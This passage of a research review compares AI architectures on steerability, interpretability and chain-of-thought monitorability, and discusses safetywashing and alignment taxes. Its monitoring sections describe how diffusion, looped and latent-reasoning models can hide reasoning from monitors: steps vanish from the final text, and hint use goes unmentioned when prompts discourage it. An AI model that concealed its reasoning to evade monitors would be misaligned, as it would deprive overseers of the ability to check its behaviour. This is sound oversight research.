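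The researchers also asked a language model to describe what whole experts do. One expert, for example, closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language. For most experts, a second model could use the description to predict fairly accurately which passages would activate the expert. Being able to describe whole experts may be a more lasting advantage, because the architecture divides the model into parts of a convenient size and a dense layer has no such parts.

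### What a steering score measures

Studies of steering are hard to compare because they use different scales. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested a dozen methods on the same scale, using two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights. They steered the models towards 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while the models followed ordinary instructions. A language model then rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

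score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

or 0 if any rating is 0. A fluent response that is all about the bridge and ignores the instruction gets ratings of 2, 0 and 2. Its ordinary average would be 1.33, but its score is 0.

The researchers also measured how well most of the methods could detect whether a text contained a concept. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The table gives averages over the two models.

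| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting: asking the model to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activities | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting the model was the most effective way to steer it. Sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had hoped would give precise control, did worse than subtracting one average activation from another. The probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts and among the worst for steering, so detecting a concept in a model does not imply being able to control it. The same method can therefore make a model look interpretable but hard to steer.

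The scores for one architecture differed ninefold between methods. They also varied by layer. In the larger model, the difference-between-averages method scored 0.322 at layer 20 but only 0.158 at layer 31. Stronger steering made responses follow the instruction less well under every method. An experiment that tried one method on two architectures, at one layer and one strength, could easily find a large difference that had nothing to do with how steerable they are.

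The link between steerability and capability also depends on the method. Prompting scored about 0.71 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, presumably because the larger model follows instructions better. Steering with a vector computed as the difference between averages scored about 0.24 on both. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but measuring steerability by prompting would partly measure capability, while measuring it with vectors might not.

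Even a single method's score on a single model is open to dispute. Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the autoencoders did badly partly because the automatic labels for their features were often shallow. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features of the larger Gemma model by matching them to the tags users put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, the autoencoders steered nearly as well as LoRA, but still worse than prompting.

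Better labels may not explain all of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that best matched a tag, and they used different concepts from AxBench's. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts, which suggests that those concepts were easier. They counted choosing a steering strength for each feature as an improvement because they believed that AxBench had used one strength for all features, but *AxBench* describes choosing it separately for each concept. Even so, the dispute shows that a steering score can change a lot when researchers change the labels and the choice of features but not the model.

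### Steering diffusion and state-space models

A diffusion language model starts with every position masked and fills in the text over many steps, so researchers can intervene repeatedly on the same words. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DLM-Scope*, trained sparse autoencoders in the same way on two diffusion models and two ordinary ones of similar size. Their steering score was

score = increase in the concept + 0.3 × improvement in fluency,

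where the second term is negative if steering makes the text less fluent. They measured it at six layers of each model. The best score was 0.38 for Dream, a diffusion model, and 0.15 for its ordinary counterpart, Qwen-2.5. Dream did better at five of the six layers.

The experiments used the same range of steering strengths for both models, but the researchers steered Dream at each of 30 steps, while Qwen produced its text in a single pass. Dream may have scored higher partly because it received more steering in total. Still, Dream's architecture allows repeated intervention, and developers could use that. To find out how much it helps, researchers could choose strengths that disturb the two models equally overall and then compare how much of the concept appears.

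Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) report in *Steering Without Breaking* that steering equally at every step also works poorly for diffusion models. They trained autoencoders on four diffusion models and tracked when different attributes of the text appeared. In a small model called MDLM, the features for topic had reached half their final change after 2% of the steps, while those for sentiment took 23%. In Dream, all the attributes emerged in the last quarter of the steps. Steering when an attribute is not emerging has little effect on it but can still damage the text.

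Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attribute forms in only one of ten steps, and that the damage from a push is the square of its strength. A push of strength 1 at every step does 10 units of damage, though only one of the pushes has any effect on the attribute. A single push at the right step has the same effect and does 1 unit of damage. More generally, Zhou and colleagues show that in an idealised model the best schedule is

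strength at each step ∝ effect of a small push ÷ damage factor,

where the damage factor measures how harmful a push is at that step. If this ratio is the same throughout, pushing evenly is already best. The more it varies, the more a schedule helps.

Nobody can observe these quantities directly, so the researchers used the growth of an attribute's features as a guide and steered hardest when those features were growing fastest. Across the four models and seven steering tasks, this consistently balanced control and quality better than even steering. It would therefore be wrong to blame a diffusion model's architecture for bad text produced by even steering. *DLM-Scope* also steered evenly, so Dream may be more steerable than its scores suggest.

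Researchers have also designed steering methods for Mamba and other state-space models. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports an average improvement of 8.27% on benchmarks across seven of these models. In a test on one benchmark, intervening on other layers or on random parts of the activity made performance worse. The size of the benefit is less certain, because the paper gives an average improvement of 23.32% for Mamba but a largest improvement of 17.5%, which is impossible if both figures use the same scale. The benchmarks also measure task performance, so the result is mainly evidence that the method can increase capability, and it can't be compared with the change of 0.15 that Paulo and colleagues found in the probability of a behaviour.

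### Telling a difficult architecture from an unsuitable tool

A steering score is only a lower bound on how well a model can be steered, because someone may find a better method. Researchers have spent far more effort on transformers than on the alternatives, so the best scores for transformers are probably closer to what is possible. When a transformer scores higher than a newer design, much of the gap may come from this extra effort. When a newer design scores higher with a method developed for transformers, the result is stronger evidence that the design is easier to steer, provided that the test doesn't favour it by accident, as the search through experts and the repeated pushes may have done.

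Researchers can separate the two explanations by putting equal effort into adapting the method to each architecture, searching for the best layer, strength and timing in both, and trying at least one method designed for each. If a small change to the original method closes the gap, that method was the problem. If several unrelated methods work on one architecture and keep failing on the other, the architecture is the more likely cause. The models would also need to be equally capable, and none of these studies both met that condition and searched fully on both architectures.

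The cause of poor steering results matters most to a developer planning several years ahead. It would make sense to fund better tools for an architecture that lacks them, but if the architecture itself is hard to steer, the money would be better spent on a different design.

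## Experiments on models that reason in hidden states

Moving a model's reasoning out of text and into its internal numbers should make the model harder to monitor. Opaque serial depth measures how much unread reasoning a design allows, but not whether people could learn to read the internal numbers. In 2026, several groups tested this on trained models. The most closely matched comparison involves DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind made by retraining one of its ordinary language models.

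### How DiffusionGemma writes

The ordinary model, Gemma 4 26B A4B, has about 25 billion weights, uses 3.8 billion of them at a time, and writes one token after another. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes how the developers made DiffusionGemma by further training this model's released weights, using less than 10% as many tokens as the original training. The two models therefore share their size, layers and most of their training, and differ mainly in how they produce text.

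DiffusionGemma writes in blocks of 256 tokens:

1. The model reads the prompt and fills the block with random tokens.
2. It passes the whole block through its layers. Attention works in both directions, so the end of the block can influence the beginning. This gives a probability for every possible token at every position.
3. It draws a token for each position, keeps the ones it is surest of, and replaces the others with new random tokens.
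4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 48 times, though about 12 is usually enough. A token that it kept in one round can still change in the next.
5. It adds the finished block to the prompt and starts another.

Text diffusion is attractive because it is fast. When a chip serves a single user, it spends most of its time loading weights from memory, and Google's *Diffusion in Text Generation Explained* points out that working on 256 tokens at once makes use of the idle time. DiffusionGemma generates about 1,500 tokens per second on one H100 chip.

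People can read the tokens in an unfinished block. But the model also passes a vector for each position from one round to the next. The vector blends the embeddings of all the possible tokens, which are the lists of numbers that represent them inside the model:

vector = sum of (probability × embedding) over all tokens.

If the model gives "cat" a probability of 60%, "dog" 30% and "fox" 10%, the vector is 0.6 × cat + 0.3 × dog + 0.1 × fox. The next round therefore receives the alternatives as well as the token the model drew. With 262,000 possible tokens, a blend could in principle hide a lot of information in thousands of tiny probabilities.

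### Whether people can read the vectors

Engels and colleagues gave two figures for DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth, 28.6 and 1.1 times Gemma's, because the depth depends on whether people can read these vectors. If they can't, an unread chain of computation can run through all 48 rounds, and the upper bound is 608,016, against 21,235 for Gemma. If they can, the chain ends after one round, and the bound is 23,571. These figures imply that each extra round adds about 12,400, so at the usual 12 to 16 rounds, the bound is roughly 8 to 10 times Gemma's if the vectors can't be read.

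To test how much the model relies on unreadable information, the researchers restricted what the vectors could carry. One version kept only the 8 most probable tokens at each position, and another kept only tokens with a probability of at least 3% (at most 33 tokens). Both spread the remaining probability evenly over all the other tokens, which erased any information it held. Both versions did as well as the original on programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Any hidden reasoning in the rest of the vector therefore isn't necessary for the model's average performance on these benchmarks.

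A short list of tokens is useful only if people can tell why each token is on it. The researchers ran DiffusionGemma on 800 prompts from real conversations and checked whether each listed token appeared in the final text, at the same position or within ten positions of it, or was close in meaning to a token that did. With the 3% rule, more than 85% of the listed tokens passed even in the first round. Most of what the model passes on therefore consists of guesses about nearby words. The test is lenient, though, because a common word like "the" will often appear within ten positions by chance.

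The version with 8 tokens was harder to interpret. Late in the process, the model assigns nearly all the probability to one token, and the other seven often match nothing. They may be noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they carry reasoning. The 3% rule therefore supports the lower depth figure better than the 8-token version does. Strictly, that figure applies only to the restricted model, since the released one still passes on complete vectors. But a developer could deploy the restricted version without lowering average performance on these benchmarks.

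### Monitoring DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4

Engels and colleagues also compared how well a monitor could infer facts about each model's reasoning from its written output. They used tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025). In some of these, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor must detect that the change affected the model's behaviour. In others, the problem can be solved only with one of a few known theorems, and the monitor looks for signs that the model used one. The two models scored about the same.

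Only 6 of the 12 question sets gave a usable comparison. In five of the others, at least one model hardly responded to the changed prompt. The remaining set tests whether a model lies about completing a task, and DiffusionGemma never lied. The result therefore covers hints and theorems, but not deception. The responses also ran over many blocks, and DiffusionGemma's reasoning has to pass from one block to the next as ordinary text, like Gemma's. Problems that fit within a single block would therefore be a harder test.

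DiffusionGemma wrote shorter chains of thought, which usually makes a model harder to monitor, so its equal score is slightly better than it looks. But the models were not equally capable, as the figures in NVIDIA's *DiffusionGemma 26B A4B IT* make clear:

| Benchmark | DiffusionGemma | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (general knowledge) | 77.6% | 82.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 73.2% | 82.3% |
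| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1% | 77.1% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1% | 88.3% |

A weaker model may need to write down more of its reasoning, which would make it easier to monitor for reasons unrelated to diffusion. Researchers could get a closer match by running the same DiffusionGemma weights both with diffusion and one token at a time, since the model can still write that way with only slightly worse performance. Any difference would then come from how the model produces text rather than from its training.

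### Reading the states without following the process

Engels and colleagues distinguish knowing what a model's intermediate states contain from working out how the model got from one state to the next. In an ordinary chain of thought, each word can depend only on earlier ones, so the order of the text roughly follows the order of the reasoning. In DiffusionGemma, every token in a block can change in every round, and later words can affect earlier ones.

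For example, the researchers asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told the model to answer first and explain afterwards. Early on, the model was split between a one-digit and a two-digit answer, and the most likely two-digit answer was 12. It therefore held two versions of the sentence, one shifted by a position to fit the extra digit. It then settled on 9, filled in the reasoning after it, and changed the answer to 8. The finished text looks as though the model had the answer from the start. Someone who read every round would see all these numbers but might struggle to piece them together into the alternatives the model had considered.

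In another case, a step of the reasoning disappeared from the final text. The model had to continue a series in which each number depends on earlier ones, but write "Gold" instead of 3 whenever a number ended in 3. Sometimes it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor that read only the final text would never see the 3. Reading every round would reveal it, but the monitor would have to process far more text.

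If a model settles on an answer immediately and then takes many more rounds to write a convincing explanation, people can also see from the record of rounds that the explanation came later. An ordinary chain of thought doesn't show whether the model had chosen its answer before explaining it.

The researchers don't know whether DiffusionGemma is this transparent because of its architecture or its training. Its vectors are blends of token embeddings by design, which keeps them close to words. But it also inherited nearly all its training from a model that reasons in ordinary text. They warn that a lot of further training on correct answers, or much larger blocks, could make the vectors less readable.

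### Decoding a latent chain of thought

In DiffusionGemma, the text is always present in some form, but other models replace the chain of thought with vectors. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) studies two ways of training such models, Coconut and CODI. Both feed the vector from the model's last layer back in as its next input, for six steps in this study, before the model writes its answer. Coconut starts with a model that writes out its reasoning and replaces the written steps one at a time with vectors. CODI trains the model on written and latent reasoning together and pushes it towards the same internal state just before the answer in both cases.

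The researchers trained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, and Llama 3.2 1B, which has about a billion. For comparison, they trained the same models to write out their reasoning or to answer immediately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on arithmetic problems and on one of two sets of logic puzzles:

| Method | Arithmetic, GPT-2 | Arithmetic, Llama | Logic, GPT-2 | Logic, Llama |
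|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 16.8 | 30.1 | 76.0 | 87.8 |
| Written reasoning | 41.6 | 59.4 | 74.2 | 95.2 |
| Coconut | 33.1 | 35.7 | 98.0 | 97.6 |
| CODI | 42.2 | 56.0 | 81.6 | 99.0 |

Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that latent reasoning's apparent advantage on the logic puzzles came from training on worked solutions, and that the vectors added almost nothing. Earlier researchers had suggested that the vectors let a model search many paths at once. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe stopped the latent reasoning early, the answers on the puzzles hardly ever changed, even with no latent steps at all. They then trained models that could answer immediately, write out their reasoning or use latent steps, so that all three methods had the same training. The latent steps changed accuracy on the puzzles by at most 0.4 percentage points compared with answering immediately.

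The models did need at least some latent steps on arithmetic, so the researchers tried to decode those steps. They used the logit lens to turn each vector into its ten most likely tokens, then searched backwards from the answer for the numbers that led to it. In one problem, a woman spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudoku puzzles. The researchers found the three results from the worked solution (30, then 40, then 70) in Coconut's vectors.

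When a model answered correctly, this search found a complete worked solution 65% to 93% of the time, depending on the model. It found solutions taken at random from other problems only 2% to 8% of the time, even with five attempts, so chance matches don't explain the higher rates. However, the search could take some numbers from the question. When every number had to come from the vectors, the rate was still 65% for Coconut on GPT-2, but only 8% to 17% for the other three models, which mostly stored results without the numbers they had combined to get them.

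A monitor won't usually have a worked solution to look for, so the researchers wrote a second program that guesses the steps from the vectors and checks each guess by changing a number in the question. If the woman does 6 crosswords instead of 3, for example, the decoded 30 should become 60. For Coconut on GPT-2, the program found a solution for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such checks, and for 67% when each had to pass all three. It found one far less often for wrong answers. This difference could help people spot mistakes, but it is less useful for safety, because a monitor matters most when a model isn't reasoning in the expected way. Dilgren and Wiegreffe claim only that the decoded steps are a plausible account of the models' reasoning, not that the models used them.

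### Comparing written and latent reasoning

A monitor doesn't need the whole chain of thought if it can detect the behaviour that matters. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared four versions of Llama 3.2 1B. One answered immediately, one wrote out its reasoning, one used the latent reasoning method CODI, and one used SIM-CoT, a variant that also trains a decoder to turn each vector back into a written step.

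The prompts included a user's guess at the answer, and the guess was always right. The researchers trained all the models further to use such hints. A model counted as relying on the hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it. The monitor received only the response to the prompt that included the hint. Its score is the chance that it rates a response that relied on the hint above one that didn't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

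The methods were only roughly matched in capability. Without hints, accuracy on the mathematics problems was 62% with written reasoning, about 56% with latent reasoning and 26% with immediate answers. On questions about everyday situations the order reversed, with accuracy of 63% for written reasoning, 64% to 66% for latent reasoning and 68% for immediate answers.

In mathematics, written reasoning often revealed when a model relied on the hint. In those cases, the model's answer contradicted its own last calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. On the everyday questions, the answer was missing from the reasoning in only 26% of the cases that relied on the hint, compared with 7% of the others. A model, like a person, can justify almost any answer to such questions, so written reasoning gave the monitor little advantage there.

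The most consistently accurate monitor was a probe trained on the model's internal numbers as it gave its answer. Ferreira and colleagues also tested the probes on new sets of questions that they had not trained them on. The table gives those scores, with the change from the original questions in brackets:

| Model | New mathematics problems | New everyday questions |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 0.90 (−0.01) | 0.88 (−0.06) |
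| Written reasoning | 0.91 (0.00) | 0.76 (−0.05) |
| CODI | 0.87 (−0.03) | 0.74 (−0.17) |
| SIM-CoT | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.53 (−0.25) |

The researchers concluded that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written. The results on the original questions support this conclusion better than the results on the new ones. On new everyday questions, the probes lost far more accuracy on the two latent models, and the probe for SIM-CoT did little better than guessing. Monitors in real use are often applied to unfamiliar material, so this may be a disadvantage of latent reasoning, though the evidence comes from one small base model.

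The probes also needed many labelled examples of a model relying on hints. Developers may have no examples of the misbehaviour they fear most, in which case they could not train a probe to detect it. A monitor can read written reasoning without such training. An ordinary language model asked to judge the written reasoning scored 0.87 on the new mathematics problems.

It is also unclear what the probes detected. If a model almost always follows correct hints, the questions where it relied on one are nearly the same as those it would otherwise have got wrong. A probe could then score well by recognising questions that are hard for the model, which might explain why the probes worked even on the model with no reasoning.

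A smaller experiment shows that probes can mislead. Fatima, in *When Depth Adds Nothing*, trained a looped model with 2.3 million weights on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. Probes at every loop got a perfect score, but so did probes on the input alone and probes on the model before it had learned the task. The probes had apparently detected the leak in the input, so their scores were not evidence about the model's reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues avoided this particular mistake, because every response they gave their monitors came from a prompt with a hint.

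### Adding loops to the same model

A looped transformer can write an ordinary chain of thought but may need it less. Speculation that GPT-6 Astra is a looped model made this possibility more pressing. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested it on Ouro, a family of looped models from ByteDance whose users can change the number of loops without retraining. They ran versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights at 4, 6 and 8 loops, on eight tasks that included a hint or an extra condition. Their score allows for the fact that a model often succeeds without the hint:

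share of successes due to the hint = (success rate with hint − success rate without) ÷ success rate with hint,

monitorability = share of successes that the monitor flags ÷ share due to the hint, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose a model succeeds 80% of the time with the hint and 40% without it. Half of its successes are then due to the hint. If the monitor flags 30% of the successes, the score is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. The score doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that flagged everything would get 1.

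More loops made the models harder to monitor on three of the eight tasks, but only when the prompt discouraged them from mentioning the hint. In one such test, going from 4 loops to 8 lowered the smaller model's score by 36 percentage points on logic problems, 17 on science and 11 on engineering. On the other five tasks, the scores for the chain of thought changed little.

Capability was closely matched, because the weights were the same and accuracy barely changed. In the same test, the smaller model's average success rate was 66.7% at 4 loops and 67.2% at 8. The chains of thought also didn't generally get shorter. Across all the tasks, changes in monitorability had no significant correlation with changes in accuracy or length. This is the best evidence so far that extra hidden computation can reduce monitorability at equal capability.

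However, Ouro's developers trained it with 4 loops, so 6 and 8 are outside its normal range. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) found that the reasoning versions of Ouro predict the text of a prompt best after the first or second loop on most datasets, and worse after each later loop. The extra loops may therefore have changed how the models handled the hint and the instructions, instead of letting them reason in secret. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training one model with 4 loops and another with 8, then testing each with the number used in its training.

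Wang and colleagues also compared a different looped model, Nanbeige4.2-3B, with six ordinary models of similar size or depth. When the prompts didn't discourage mentioning the hint, Nanbeige averaged 81% and the others scored 67% to 77%. When the prompts did discourage it, Nanbeige roughly matched the best of the others. But the models differed in training data and capability, and Nanbeige runs its layers only twice, so the comparison is little evidence about models that loop many times. Wang and colleagues also cite a contrary finding from a September 2026 post by Kuhn and colleagues, that deep recurrent models were less robustly monitorable than normal ones in one setting.

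### What happens during the loops

A loop that only refines a choice the model has already made is less worrying than one that does the reasoning. Olszowiec and colleagues examined eight looped models from four families, with between 1.3 and 3.5 billion weights. Every loop in a looped model ends at the same place in the network, so researchers can apply the model's normal final step after each loop to see what the model would have written if it had stopped there.

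In six of the eight models, 76% to 89% of the answer tokens never changed after the first loop. Another model, LoopUS, needed two loops to settle most tokens. Only Huginn settled its tokens gradually, with 33% settled in the first loop and 90% after 8 to 11 of its 16 loops. In none of the models did tokens change noticeably more often on harder mathematics problems.

This suggests that most current looped models do little hidden reasoning about the next word. But the test covers only that word. Later loops could still prepare information for words further on, which the test would not detect.

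The attention heads, the separate units within each attention step, also kept roughly the same roles from loop to loop. Researchers should therefore be able to classify heads in looped transformers with the methods they use for ordinary ones, without needing a separate explanation for each loop.

The models differed most in how they responded to random noise. Ouro and LoopUS read the prompt once, then carry it from loop to loop only in their internal state. The other models reread the prompt in every loop. Noise twice the size of the starting state lowered the share of safety requests that Ouro-1.4B refused from 73% to 25%, though most of the changed answers were confused rather than harmful. Noise four times the size of the state destroyed the answers of every model that reads the prompt once, while the models that reread it were largely unaffected even by noise fifty times the size of the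 state.

The test was harder for Ouro and LoopUS than for the models that reread the prompt, so it is only limited evidence that rereading makes an architecture safer. In Ouro and LoopUS, the noise damaged the only copy of the prompt. In the other models, it damaged a starting state that is already random, and their training had prepared them for that. Those models also rarely refused anything even without noise, so the test can't show whether their refusals would survive it.

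### Architecture, training method and size

Much of the readability of Coconut and CODI probably comes from their training on written solutions. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) describes a model whose training went further by including a decoder that turns its latent thoughts back into text. The decoded text contained every intermediate result in the right order on about half the questions, a higher share than for any other latent model in the comparison. When the researchers changed an intermediate value, the decoded reasoning usually changed to match. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because it had its own decoder while the researchers read the other models with the logit lens.

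A decoder doesn't guarantee readable reasoning, though. On everyday questions, SIM-CoT's decoder produced nearly the same phrase, beginning with "People", for every step. Decoders may work better for arithmetic, where each step has a definite result.

Studies also disagree about whether readable patterns in the vectors are evidence of reasoning. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) found that a simple linear formula could reconstruct written steps from the vectors with high accuracy, in models with up to 8 billion weights. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) found that patterns other researchers had attributed to latent reasoning also appeared in similar models that don't feed their vectors back, and even in untrained models. A formula might therefore reconstruct the steps partly from information about the question that the vectors would contain even without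 reasoning. Changing the vectors and seeing how the answer changes is a stronger test. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* also tried this, and found that adjusting the vectors improved the models' performance.

The evidence about size is just as mixed. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe moved from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model, the share of Coconut's answers with a verified solution fell by up to 49 percentage points, but CODI's share changed by at most 8. Size alone therefore doesn't seem to make latent reasoning unreadable, since both shares should then have fallen. Llama also differs from GPT-2 in its design and training data, so Coconut's fall may have a cause other than size.

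Dilgren and Wiegreffe suspect that their decoding methods would fail on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining, without written solutions to imitate. Ouro and Huginn both learned to loop in pretraining. According to Olszowiec and colleagues' review of earlier work, people can decode Ouro's internal states directly, but attempts to decode Huginn's gave fluctuating results and revealed no clear hidden chain of thought. Ouro can stop after any loop, so its training may have favoured a usable prediction after each one. Huginn's training used a random number of loops, averaging 32. The two models also learned from different data, so the comparison can't show which of these differences made Huginn harder to decode.

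## Comparisons across many models

With dozens of models instead of two, researchers can test whether a proxy for alignability correlates with capability. If the correlation is strong enough, a developer who measures the proxy may only be measuring capability.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, ran this test on the benchmarks that developers use to measure safety. They worried about what they called safetywashing, in which a company trains a larger model and advertises its higher score on a safety benchmark as progress on safety, when the model has only become more capable.

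### Extracting a capability score

The method has three steps:

1. The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which covered subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled every benchmark to have the same average and spread.
2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most. This sum is a model's capability score.
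3. They ranked the models by capability score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the same order, 0% means no relation, and −100% means the reverse order.

A single number per model accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' benchmark results. On this measure, Llama-3 70B scored 4.58, Llama-2 7B scored −1.86, and a Qwen model with half a billion weights scored −7.56. The researchers also correlated the safety benchmarks with training compute, for the 21 models whose compute they could find or estimate, and mostly got similar results.

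To judge what counts as a high correlation, they noted that scores on the mathematics sections of two American college entrance tests, the SAT and the ACT, have a correlation of 81.5%. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark with a correlation in this range is about as close to capability as one capability test is to the next. In this table, a higher score on the benchmark always means a safer model:

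| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on overseeing AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving responses that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
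| GCG | Resisting prompts that a program has optimised to get harmful answers | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability, and their names were a poor guide to which ones. More capable models did better on ETHICS, which tests knowledge of what people consider wrong, and flattered users more on the sycophancy test, even though both benchmarks sound like tests of character. Results also differed within BBQ, which tests for social bias using some questions that are ambiguous and others that include enough information to answer them. The correlation with capability was −37.3% for the ambiguous questions and 76.8% for the others, which mostly test reading.

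Ren and colleagues concluded that developers' common measures of alignment mostly measure capability. Their evidence comes from MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two responses. People prefer competent answers, so competent models score well on these benchmarks whatever their goals are. The benchmarks therefore don't test alignment in Christiano's sense, and the result doesn't show whether that kind of alignment can be separated from capability.

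### Removing capability from a measure

Sometimes researchers can subtract the part of a score that comes from capability. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of this, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if it was right, 0 if it was wrong). For a model that is always equally confident,

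Brier score = (confidence − accuracy)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

Only one term of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident, while another is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better). The first model looks better calibrated only because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. When Ren and colleagues used the calibration term alone, the correlation fell to 20.1%.

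They prefer measures that leave out capability in this way over a rule that researchers should compare only equally capable models, because such a rule is easy to ignore. Early researchers on image recognition in bad conditions, for instance, used measures that adjusted for capability, but later ones drifted back to measures that didn't. For alignability, nobody has a formula that splits interpretability or monitorability into a capability term and a remainder, so researchers studying those properties still have to match models by capability.

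### Why a high correlation can hide a difference between designs

A proxy can follow capability closely and still differ between architectures. Suppose six models, three of each design, have these invented scores:

| Design | Capability | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 50 |
| B | 50 | 45 |
| A | 60 | 60 |
| B | 70 | 55 |
| A | 80 | 70 |
| B | 90 | 65 |

The rankings by capability and by monitorability have a correlation of 83%, so the method in *Safetywashing* would class this proxy as a capability measure. But within each design, monitorability rises by 5 points for every 10 points of capability, and at any given capability a model of design A scores 10 points higher on monitorability than one of design B. The correlation doesn't reveal this 10-point gap, which would matter to a developer choosing between the designs. Drawing a separate line for each design reveals the gap, which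 is why Gao and colleagues traced frontiers for their sparse and dense models.

Ren and colleagues' own data contain a similar case. Training models to chat raised their calibration error by 11.5% on average, but the correlation between calibration and accuracy was low both before and after. A correlation within a group of models can't detect a shift in the group's average.

Low correlations are just as easy to misread. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation with capability near zero, and Ren and colleagues accept that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good. They also count strongly negative correlations as safe from safetywashing, because a company can't improve such a score by training a bigger model. That is reasonable for their purpose, but for assessing alignability separately, a correlation of −87.5% is as much of a problem as one of 87.5%,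 because capability largely determines the score in both cases.

Ren and colleagues advise working on problems that persist as models grow and leaving the rest to scaling. One objection is that a correlation between rankings doesn't measure how good any model is. If most attacks succeeded against every model, but slightly fewer succeeded against the more capable ones, the correlation could be 100% and the problem would still need work. Ren and colleagues partly allow for this by also looking at how steeply scores rise with capability.

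The study offers little direct evidence about alignability because it left out transparency, which had no well-established benchmarks. It also deliberately mixed many model families so that no one architecture would dominate the results. This makes the averages more trustworthy but leaves the effect of architecture unexamined. Interpretability, one of the proxies in use, had at least one earlier test, in which the more accurate of nine vision models were no easier to interpret.

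### Measured and negative alignment taxes

Researchers can avoid some of these confusions by training the same model with and without alignment and comparing its performance. Anthropic did this in its early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give the kind of response people prefer when they compare pairs. Bai and colleagues reported in 2022 that after this training, models with fewer than about 10 billion weights got worse at other tasks, a loss known as an alignment tax, while larger models got better. Askell and colleagues, also at Anthropic, had similarly found in 2021 that alignment reduced the performance of small models somewhat and that of large ones little or not at all.

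These results are dated, and the threshold of 10 billion weights is specific to the models and training methods of the time. But they are still a reason for caution when comparing the alignment taxes of new designs on small models. If the tax shrinks with size, a design with a high tax at 1 billion weights might have a low one at 100 billion.

*The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay that cites Bai and colleagues' result, argues that alignment can make a system more capable than its unaligned counterpart. Its main example is RLHF. GPT-4 is far more useful and far better behaved than its base model, and every leading company adopted RLHF, including some that, in the essay's view, hardly care about alignment. If alignment methods also make systems more capable, competition will lead companies to adopt them.

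The measured alignment tax depends on which unaligned model is used for comparison. One commenter argued that people who rate responses reward both helpfulness and harmlessness, and that the gain in capability comes from the helpfulness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a raw model scores 50 on useful tasks, the same model after RLHF scores 70, and a version trained with equal effort for helpfulness alone scores 72. The alignment tax is −20 points compared with the raw model, but +2 compared with the helpfulness-only version, which is what a careless company would build. Another commenter similarly argued that money spent on alignment is still a tax if the company knows a cheaper way to raise capability.

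The essay's reply is that GPT-4 differs from its raw version in far more than refusing some requests, and that some techniques inherently improve both alignment and capability. It concedes a further objection, that alignment research could make AI more useful on average while the easiest powerful AI to build remained a dangerous one. The alignment tax that matters most would then still be positive even though the measured tax was negative.

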